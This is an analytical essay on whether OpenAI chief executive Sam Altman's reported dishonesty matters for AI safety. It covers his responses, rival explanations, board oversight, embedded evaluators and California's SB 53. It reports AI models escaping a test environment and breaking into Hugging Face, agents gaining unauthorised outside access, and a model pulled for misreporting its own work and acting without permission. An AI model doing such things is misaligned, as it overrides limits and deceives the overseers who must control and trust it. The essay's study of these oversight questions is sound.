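The rule's scope is also unclear. Some psychiatrists advise courts or the CIA, and *Interpreting the Goldwater Rule* (2017) points out that a broad reading would complicate that work.

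The rule does not apply to Altman's colleagues, company directors or journalists, so the board member broke no professional code by using the word "sociopathic". Lilienfeld and his colleagues note that psychologists have no comparable rule. But Lilienfeld's argument does not make the remark a diagnosis. He wanted experts to combine informant reports with other evidence, and none of the people known to have used the word about Altman was offering an expert assessment.

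## How does Altman answer, and what else could explain the conduct?

Altman gave his fullest public answer to the New Yorker investigation on Friday 10 April 2026, four days after it appeared. At about 3:45 a.m. that day, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his San Francisco home. Fortune (2026) reported that it set an exterior gate on fire. Nobody was hurt.

Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police allegedly found him carrying kerosene and a document called "Your Last Warning", which called for killing AI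 companies' CEOs and investors. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

That afternoon Altman published a family photograph and a long statement on his blog. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes much of the statement. He wrote that there had been "an incendiary article about me a few days ago", and that he had brushed aside someone's warning that it made things more dangerous for him. Now, he wrote, he was awake in the middle of the night, angry, and thinking he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives".

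Altman later conceded on X that he should have picked a different adjective for the article, and said he had been having a hard day, according to The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*. In the words The Decoder quotes, he does not withdraw the suggestion that the article had put him at risk.

As Farrow pointed out, the suspect made extremist statements before the article came out. The document is another reason to doubt that the article drove him. Prosecutors say the document attacked AI and listed the names and addresses of several executives and investors, and court papers quoted by Fortune mention "our impending extinction". Someone who wanted to kill AI executives because he feared extinction would have had a motive without an article about Altman's honesty. The article could still have affected whom he chose or when he acted.

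The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, also complained of "incendiary rhetoric", but she meant the public argument about AI in general. Farrow told taz that anyone looking for inflammatory words could start with Altman, who had built his company on warnings that AI might kill everyone. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* made a similar argument, quoting a 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The columnist, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, added that none of this meant Altman deserved to be attacked.

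That Sunday, police responded to reports of shots near Altman's home and arrested two people. TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s weekend* counted this as a second attack, but Platformer reported that OpenAI considered the shooting unrelated.

### What does the blog post concede?

Altman wrote that he was not proud of being conflict-averse, which had "caused great pain for me and OpenAI". He was also not proud of "handling myself badly in a conflict with our previous board", which had led to a huge mess for the company. He called himself a flawed person in an exceptionally complex situation and apologised to people he had hurt. He also accepted that OpenAI was no longer a startup and had to operate more predictably, which is close to what its business partners had asked for.

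These are admissions about temperament and management. TheWrap, The Decoder and TechRadar quote the post at length, but in those passages Altman doesn't say whether he told the directors anything false, and he doesn't discuss GPT-4 Turbo, the safety approvals or the Microsoft contract. The sentence about the board is also ambiguous enough that readers could agree with it whether they think he lied or was clumsy. The directors accused him of a lack of candour before the firing, but "handling myself badly in a conflict" could refer only to how he behaved once the quarrel had started.

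Altman described the company's quarrels as personal disagreements between "well-meaning people", made worse by the stakes. This is generous to Sutskever and Amodei, but it treats an accusation of dishonesty as a difference of opinion.

Altman often told Farrow and Marantz that he did not remember particular episodes. thezvi, quoting one of these answers, corrected it to "Altman claims he does not remember this". It is ordinary for someone who has so many meetings to forget one from 2019. Saying he does not remember is also the safest answer when someone else kept notes, and it leaves the other person's account undisputed.

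### Has he answered the word "sociopath"?

Altman does not appear to have responded directly in public to being called a sociopath. He came closest under oath in May 2026, when Musk's lawyer, Molo, opened his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman said. When Molo said that business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that," Bloomberg Government reported.

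Molo also asked Altman whether he always told the truth. Altman said he was sure there were times in his life when he had not, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Almost anyone would have to say the same, so this was a minor admission.

Molo relied heavily on Altman's former colleagues when he cross-examined him. He cited seven former OpenAI officials who had said Altman was not trustworthy, DW reported. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) names Murati, Sutskever and Toner among those whose testimony Molo used. Asked about McCauley's statement that he had created a "toxic culture of lying", Altman said he had not heard her testimony, according to Futurism. When Molo tried to raise the New Yorker investigation, the judge quickly stopped him, Tech Brew reported. Altman's lawyers later complained in a filing of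 "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations".

A denial from Altman would have been weak evidence, because a man would deny being a sociopath whether or not he had a conscience. Altman also had a practical reason not to respond to the word, since any reply would have produced more headlines linking him to it. His explanations of what he did are more useful, because people can compare them with the episodes.

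### Five explanations

| Explanation | Who proposes it | What evidence would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| He avoids conflict | Altman; Farrow thinks it is part of the answer | His false assurances went mainly to people whom the truth would have upset |
| He believes his own pitch | Sue Yoon; Farrow and Marantz largely agree | His private messages were as confident as his public promises |
| He manipulates people deliberately | His harshest critics | Messages show he knew a statement was false when he made it |
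| He changed his mind | Altman | His private views changed when his public ones did, sometimes against OpenAI's interests |
| His rivals trust only themselves | Altman | The people who left distrust other AI leaders about as much as they distrust him |

More than one of these can be true. Farrow, for example, thinks that Altman dislikes conflict and also believes much of what he says.

### Avoiding conflict

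Conflict avoidance fits the everyday complaints best. Sutskever said that Altman told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run, and Murati said he put off controversial decisions. According to a New Yorker passage quoted by thezvi, he also allegedly offered the same job to two people and told contradictory stories about who should appear on a live stream. Someone who cannot bear to disappoint the person in front of him would behave this way.

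Farrow said in the WNYC Studios interview that Altman "very often wants what you want in this moment". Marantz recalled that one person had called Altman "the Michael Jordan of listening". A talent for working out what people want to hear makes pleasing them easier and more tempting.

Conflict aversion is a much weaker explanation for statements that started a conflict. If Amodei's notes are right, Altman summoned him and his sister and accused them of plotting a coup, which would be odd for a conflict-averse manager. Altman also had no quarrel to avoid when he reportedly told colleagues that he was a table tennis champion.

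Altman can also endure a fight. After the 2023 firing he set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house, and he told the New Yorker that his phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day. In the same blog post in which he regretted being conflict-averse, he said he was proud of having refused Musk unilateral control of OpenAI. People who avoid small arguments sometimes end up in big ones, so this doesn't refute his claim to be conflict-averse. But it suggests that he avoids telling people unwelcome things to their faces, rather than avoiding conflict in general.

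The GPT-4 Turbo episode is harder to excuse. Telling Murati that the legal department had exempted the model from review would have let Altman avoid an argument about a delay. But if her account is right, he misreported Kwon's opinion, and a wish to avoid conflict could explain that false statement without making it an honest mistake.

### Believing his own pitch

Yoon, the former director, told the New Yorker that Altman was "not this Machiavellian villain". Futurism reported that she thought he was "too caught up in his own self-belief" and so did things that made no sense to people living in the real world. Farrow holds a similar view. He said someone close to Altman thought Altman had no self-doubt, which Farrow called a superpower.

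Experiments make Yoon's reading more plausible. In *Deception and self-deception* (2019), the economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele gave people a difficult test and told half of them they could earn money by convincing others they had done well. Those people became more confident in their performance, even when reporting it privately. Greater confidence also made people more persuasive face to face. In a later study with Egon Tripodi, they found that debaters randomly assigned to one side of a motion became more inclined to believe that side.

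A man who has spent twenty years raising money may well have talked himself into much of what he told investors. People can more easily persuade themselves when the facts leave room for optimism, such as how soon a technology will arrive or how much a company will be worth, than about whether a lawyer said a particular thing last week. Yoon's explanation therefore fits Altman's forecasts and promises far better than the GPT-4 Turbo episode or his reported denial of a contract provision that Amodei had just read aloud to him.

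One large broken promise could fit either explanation. In 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to keep very capable AI under human control, and pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told the New Yorker that it got between 1% and 2%. Some of its researchers believed the better hardware was going to profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, called the pledge "a pretty effective retention tool".

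If Altman sincerely expected to hand over the 20%, he was overoptimistic in the way Yoon describes. But when Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic. That suggests at least one senior executive knew this, though not that Altman did. Internal budgets from the week of the announcement would be better evidence of whether he was sincere than anyone's recollection of his manner.

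### Deliberate manipulation

Altman's harshest critics think he knowingly deceives people to get what he wants. This explanation fits best where the alleged falsehood was specific and useful. A false report of Kwon's opinion could have avoided a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, and a false report of McCauley's intentions could have helped remove Toner from the board.

In the summer of 2017, Altman reportedly warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI could not keep up without billions in public money. When pressed for evidence, he said, "I've heard things." He told an official he would follow up with evidence but never did, according to the passage thezvi quotes. Altman says he does not recall describing China's efforts in exactly that way. He may have made the story up, or he may have repeated a rumour he believed because it suited him. Telling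 which would require knowing what he had heard and from whom.

The main problem with this explanation is that people could easily catch him. Murati only had to ask Kwon, the Amodeis could bring in the executive whom Altman had supposedly quoted, and anyone could test the table tennis claim by playing him. A careful schemer would choose lies that were harder to check. Critics can reply that the record omits the lies nobody caught, which is true, but the known ones still look more like carelessness than strategy.

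thezvi, who thinks Altman lies a lot, offers a version that avoids this difficulty. He disagrees with the board member that wanting to please people and not caring about the consequences of deceiving them are "almost never seen in the same person". In his view the two often go together, particularly in California. The aim is to keep everyone feeling good and doing what you need, and you are mostly indifferent to whether the statements this takes are true. He thinks Altman carries a common habit to an extreme.

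The philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew the same distinction in his essay *On Bullshit*. A liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't much care what the truth is. Someone like that would tell easily checked falsehoods, contradict himself within the hour and be puzzled when people objected. This reading covers the widest range of episodes, but it is hard to test because indifference to the truth could explain almost any false statement.

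Private documents could show whether Altman is a schemer or merely careless. One example is an email to the board, dated 1 October 2022, that came out in the Musk trial. As Willison quotes it, Altman wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. The motive was hard-nosed, but here he was candid about it with the directors he is accused of misleading.

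### A change of mind

Altman has said that his views evolved and that he had to adapt to changing circumstances, an explanation Farrow considered not totally unfair. It mostly concerns his public positions. In 2015 he wrote that a superhuman AI might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal. In his June 2025 post "The Gentle Singularity", he compared the alignment problem (making an AI's goals match what people want) to the algorithms that tempt people to keep scrolling on Instagram.

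Marantz told WNYC Studios that "either you were lying then or you're lying now". Remnick objected that research might have made Altman less alarmed. Marantz answered that Altman could have argued this but had instead redefined the problem.

That is a fair complaint about the argument Altman gave, but the dilemma overlooks that people can change their minds without explaining themselves well. The reversal is also less complete than Marantz made it sound. In the blog post of 10 April, Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified. Infobae reported that, in an interview with the Indian podcaster Raj Shamani, he named two ways that everything could go very wrong: humans losing control of far more capable systems, and one person, company or country gaining too much power.

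The emphasis has changed more clearly. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) described a world in which AI gives people more capability and agency, but warned that a good outcome was not guaranteed. TechRadar noted that artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI was founded to build safely, came up only in passing.

Critics point out that each change suited the business. thezvi argues that Altman played up the dangers when this helped him recruit worried researchers and played them down once emphasizing them got in the way, although he suspects Altman was candid for longer than was good for the company. The match between Altman's opinions and his interests doesn't establish whether he was sincere, because the experiments on self-persuasion suggest that honest people's beliefs also drift toward what benefits them.

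A change of mind prompted by new evidence about AI cannot explain why Altman took two apparently conflicting positions in the same weeks. In February 2026, Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models to launch autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance. According to Marantz, Altman said publicly that OpenAI stood with Anthropic while he was privately negotiating for the same contract. Altman could have supported a competitor's principles and still wanted its customer, particularly if he hoped to get similar limits into OpenAI's contract.

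His record on regulation is similar. Former Biden administration officials told the reporters that he had urged them to regulate AI more heavily. But according to Platformer, OpenAI lobbied against a California safety bill, SB 1047, and tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act. Someone can sincerely want regulation and still oppose a particular bill, though this explanation becomes less convincing the more bills they oppose.

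### Rivals who trust only themselves

In his interview with Altman, Shamani asked why the people who had started the AI boom with Altman had gone their separate ways, naming Murati, Sutskever, Amodei and Musk. Altman replied, without naming anyone, that something happens in many people's heads and they trust only themselves to build this technology because the stakes are so high. He said they reason that someone else's approach is bad, so they cannot let power concentrate in that person's hands.

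He made a related argument in his blog post of 10 April, comparing the contest over artificial general intelligence to the "ring of power" in Tolkien. Once people have seen it, he argued, they want to control it. Marantz partly agrees. He thinks Altman, Amodei and Musk all consider almost anything worth doing to win. If so, Altman's theory applies to him as much as to the people who left him.

It fits Musk best, since he wanted control of OpenAI and started his own company after failing to get it. It also helps explain why disputes led people to found new laboratories rather than just resign. It fits Amodei less well, because he founded Anthropic with his sister and several other colleagues who left with him. He evidently trusted some people besides himself, and they had also worked with Altman.

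The theory doesn't explain the criticism from Toner and McCauley, who did not start AI companies, or from Microsoft's executives, who complained about contracts. It also explains why people might distrust Altman but not whether he told them the truth, since someone too ambitious to work under anybody can still remember correctly what his boss said.

### The people who stood by him

In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened in a letter to leave with Altman. If he misled everyone he dealt with, his critics have to explain why so many people who worked for him wanted him back.

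The letter is mostly about the directors, though. According to Fortune (2023), its signatories told the directors they were not competent to oversee OpenAI, and accused them of negotiating in bad faith and providing no evidence against Altman. Most of the staff had probably never negotiated with him over a contract or a safety review, and the worst complaints come from those negotiations. When Shamani asked what he had done right, Altman said the support was not about him in particular and came from having gathered people who shared a mission.

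Several people who defended Altman under their own names did so on a particular point, as Graham did on Y Combinator and thezvi did on the break with Musk. Brockman supported him more broadly, resigning on the day the board fired Altman and returning with him. Brockman has seen more of Altman at work than most of the critics have, but he is also OpenAI's president, and Sutskever wrote a memo about him too.

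## Does the character of an AI company's chief executive matter for safety?

The argument that Altman's character matters for safety has four steps. Advanced AI may do grave harm. The chief executive of a company that builds it has a large say in how the company trains, tests and releases it. Directors, employees, regulators and the public cannot inspect most of that work, so they depend on what he tells them. If he misleads them, they may allow something they would otherwise have stopped.

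The safety concern doesn't depend on Altman being a sociopath, because a board that hears something false is equally misinformed whether the speaker is a people pleaser or a schemer. His motive matters more for choosing a remedy. A people pleaser might do better if he had to give his assurances in writing, while a schemer would try to weaken any controls the board set up.

Many people reject the first step. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, calling warnings of extinction "doomsday narratives". But lesser harms became hard to dismiss in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models.

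OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 supports the second step. Under the framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for powerful models, and the company's leadership can approve or reject its advice. A board committee oversees those decisions.

The third step has a gap, because a chief executive can pass on only what he knows. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its AI agents only when Hugging Face reported the attack days later. Altman could not have warned the directors during those days, however candid he was.

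### Who makes this argument?

Shortly before the 2023 firing, Sutskever told three directors that he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button" for artificial general intelligence. The remark appears in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarises an Atlantic article adapted from Karen Hao's book. His objection covers more than honesty, since an honest person could still be too reckless to have that much power. The remark doesn't prove that the board fired Altman over a particular danger, and WilmerHale found that product safety was not the reason.

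Althaus and Baumann (2020) argued more generally, in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, that people with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits often rise to power. They noted that dictators with these traits were involved in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. With advanced technology, including AI that transforms society, they argued, such people could endanger humanity's whole future or cause suffering on an enormous scale.

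They proposed, among other things, developing better measures of such traits. Some later work has taken this up, including a post on how to define and measure malevolence and another on reasons for optimism about measuring it, both listed on EA Forum's *Risks from malevolent actors* page. The field is still small. In its own *Risks from malevolent actors*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours recommends the problem only "sometimes", because it knows of fewer good opportunities to work on it than on its top priorities.

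This literature doesn't fit the complaints about Altman well. A chief executive can mislead his directors about a safety panel without being a sadist or a narcissist, and research on psychopathic traits in business leaders gives little reason to assume that he has those traits. Screening for malevolence, even if it worked, might pass someone who tells each person what they want to hear. The essay's more useful point for an AI company is that a bad leader can do more damage as the technology he controls becomes more powerful.

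### Should institutions carry the weight instead?

Sutskever's image of a button assumes that one person will have a finger on it. Marcus objects to giving one person that power. He asked whether readers would want Altman deciding "unilaterally" to release a model that could enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack, and suggested outside review of Altman's decisions. His argument started from Altman's character, but outside review would make sense for anyone in that position, since honest people also misjudge risks.

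The best example supporting this view comes from Murati's testimony about GPT-4 Turbo. A review procedure existed, and she could insist on it after checking with Kwon, so Altman's word alone did not decide whether the model needed review.

Comparing companies also supports the institutional view. In July, according to CBS News, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. If similar accidents happen under both Altman and Amodei, differences between the two men probably aren't the main cause.

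Still, the check depended on Murati choosing to make it. Another executive might have taken Altman's word. An institution meant to restrain executives works only if people use it and those executives can't dismantle it.

### Does Altman remove constraints?

Carroll Wainwright, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks Altman removes his own constraints once they start to limit him. OpenAI has complained about anonymous sources, but Wainwright gave his name. The company has, however, given its own reasons for some of the changes that fit his description.

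One example is the cap on investors' returns, which OpenAI introduced in 2019 and dropped in its restructuring. It completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, the day Bellan (2025) published *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*. Altman had told employees that May that a cap made sense when a single effort might dominate artificial general intelligence, but not in a world with many good AI companies. His argument is reasonable, but OpenAI dropped the cap just as the profits were starting to look enormous.

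OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power to the superalignment team changed more quietly. The company disbanded the team in May 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported that in August, after Jan Leike had said OpenAI broke the promise, Altman reaffirmed a commitment of at least 20%. But his post, which appears in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, committed the 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company". That is much easier to meet, because a company can count a lot of ordinary work as safety.

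Other changes went against Wainwright's pattern. When OpenAI set up a safety committee in May 2024, Altman was one of the directors leading it, which looked like self-policing. He left it that September, and it became an independent committee of the board. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI also dropped a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business.

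In these few cases, constraints that outsiders could enforce seem to have lasted better than promises that only OpenAI could enforce. That fits Wainwright's charge, but the same would be true of many companies whose chief executives aren't accused of lying.

### Who can overrule Altman now?

The board of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation, can dismiss Altman, as any Delaware company's board can dismiss its chief executive. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the Group's board members and can remove them. When this arrangement began, the Foundation's board and the Group's board had mostly the same members, including Altman.

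OpenAI made commitments to the two attorneys general so that they would not oppose its restructuring. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and it can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own thresholds would permit it. This power is more practical than dismissal, which was almost the only power the directors had over Altman in 2023. When firing him failed, three of the four directors who had voted for it lost their seats.

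The everyday process is newer. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, a model now needs a safety review to move from research to use by employees, and another before release to outsiders. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Foundation's committee. This wording leaves open how many determinations reach the directors, who would still be reading a case that the company had prepared.

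The process has stopped at least one release. In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Zvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model had become more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Altman said the decision was normal because the model would not have been good for users.

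He deserves some credit for that, and so do the researchers who raised the problem. But a model that misreports its own work is also a bad product, so the safer choice was also good for business. He would face a harder test if safety staff feared a model that customers would love.

Some of the people who would have to say no have left OpenAI. In August, *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* (Tom's Guide) reported that three senior people concerned with ethics, safety or the mission had left within weeks. OpenAI has been moving safety staff closer to the teams that build its models, which could help them catch problems earlier but also make it harder for them to object. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

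Two public officials have questioned whether the arrangements work. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked Altman when the safety committee had learned of the Hugging Face breach and whether the company had ever rejected the committee's recommendations. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and refused to give his investigators detailed information. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

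Bonta blamed "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth", the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported. He did not name Altman as a defendant. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the allegations are true, OpenAI's habits as an organisation were at least as dangerous to the public as Altman's own.

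### Has Altman kept his promise on outside evaluators?

The character of an AI company's chief executive has not mattered for safety so far. On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, Altman promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access to OpenAI's systems. That month, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the think tank GovAI, recommended that such arrangements include continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way for evaluators to escalate a concern.

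Outside evaluators had worked under tight limits before. When the nonprofit METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

OpenAI announced the first four assessors on 16 November. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected the terms.

| Assessor | What it will study | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
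| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, over four months | It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, over six weeks | It cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
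| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said that none of the four will have access to OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. "Employee-like" is not a fair description of this access, because an ordinary employee can read Slack and talk to colleagues.

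OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to make the assessments deeper, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Under its terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes staff working on site and reporting to the public as well as the company. Zvi thinks the pilots are worth having and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to run them. However, OpenAI had agreed to independent assessments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

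Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) was harsher, objecting that the company had a say over so much of what the assessors could examine. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) Zvi complained more specifically that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Altman set no date, so he could still keep the promise. But Mikita Balesni, who worked on alignment at OpenAI until October, says he watched outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why, when Altman had already publicly committed to more, and "nobody had a good answer".

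### What protects an employee who speaks up?

Balesni was one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired that month, along with Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information, and denied punishing them for raising concerns. Korbak, who was METR's main technical contact during its Hugging Face investigation, wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him was how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking.

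In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the safety committee that their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also said they had coordinated their outside contacts with directors and senior executives. Without the messages, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had good grounds for firing them. The fear could spread whether or not it did, since other employees don't know what is allowed.

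California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, offers some protection. It requires the biggest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its plan for complying with this law and the European Union's AI Act.

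SB 53 also forbids a developer to retaliate against employees responsible for managing these risks who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law. It covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act, but does not list outside evaluators such as METR. The law may therefore not help Korbak if OpenAI fired him for what he told METR, though he might have a case if it fired him for warning his managers of a sufficiently serious and specific danger.

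One clause bars a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its most advanced models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A court judging a statement by Altman would have to ask whether he believed what he said, which his critics and defenders have argued about for years. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

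Much depends on how California enforces the law. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices in carrying it out will affect AI governance far beyond California. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists whistleblower protection and independent checks on safety claims among the gaps in regulation.

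### One release, decided three ways

Suppose an AI company has a new model ready, and its rules allow release if the model escapes from a test network in no more than 5% of attempts. In 200 attempts, the safety team counts 14 escapes, or 7%. The product team reviews the logs and argues that 10 of the 14 were scoring errors, which would leave four escapes, or 2%. The safety team disagrees, and a rival is about to launch a similar model.

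If the chief executive decides alone, he has heard both teams, so the decision depends on his judgment and on whether he is honest with himself. The experiments on self-persuasion suggest that someone who badly wants to launch will find the 2% figure more convincing than he should. His honesty towards others matters only afterwards, when he tells customers and regulators that the model passed.

If the board relies on the chief executive's briefing to decide, his honesty matters most. He can tell the directors that the model scored 2%, well within the limit, without mentioning the 7%. His statement would be true by the product team's count. OpenAI's directors were in a similar position over the GPT-4 enhancements in December 2022. Toner eventually asked for the documents, but a director has to suspect something before asking for them.

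SB 53 gives the safety team another way to reach the directors. The largest developers must have an anonymous channel for reporting dangers, and must share the reports with their directors at least once a quarter. A report could easily reach the directors too late to affect a launch planned for next week.

If the board has its own evaluators, they can read the 14 logs themselves and rely much less on the chief executive's summary. They still need his cooperation, because he could give them an earlier version of the model, leave out some logs, or keep them away from the safety team.

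The table uses invented numbers to show how much each arrangement relies on the chief executive. It gives the chance that the unsafe model is released, assuming that the safety team is right and that the directors will stop the release if anyone tells them about the problem. It also assumes that evaluators find the problem 80% of the time with full access and 30% of the time with restricted access.

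| What the board relies on | He is candid 90% of the time | He is candid 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| His briefing alone | 10% | 50% |
| His briefing and evaluators with restricted access | 7% | 35% |
| His briefing and evaluators with full access | 2% | 10% |

The less candid chief executive adds 40 percentage points to the risk with the briefing alone, and eight points with fully informed evaluators (bottom row). The board's risk still depends on his character in the second case, but much less.

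The calculation assumes that the chief executive can't interfere with the evaluators, but one who hides a disputed test from his directors might also restrict the evaluators' access. If he can do this whenever he has something to hide, the risks in the bottom row rise to 7% and 35%, the same as if the evaluators had never had full access. The directors could prevent this by hiring the evaluators themselves, under a contract he cannot change. The assessors who started work at OpenAI in November have agreements with the company.
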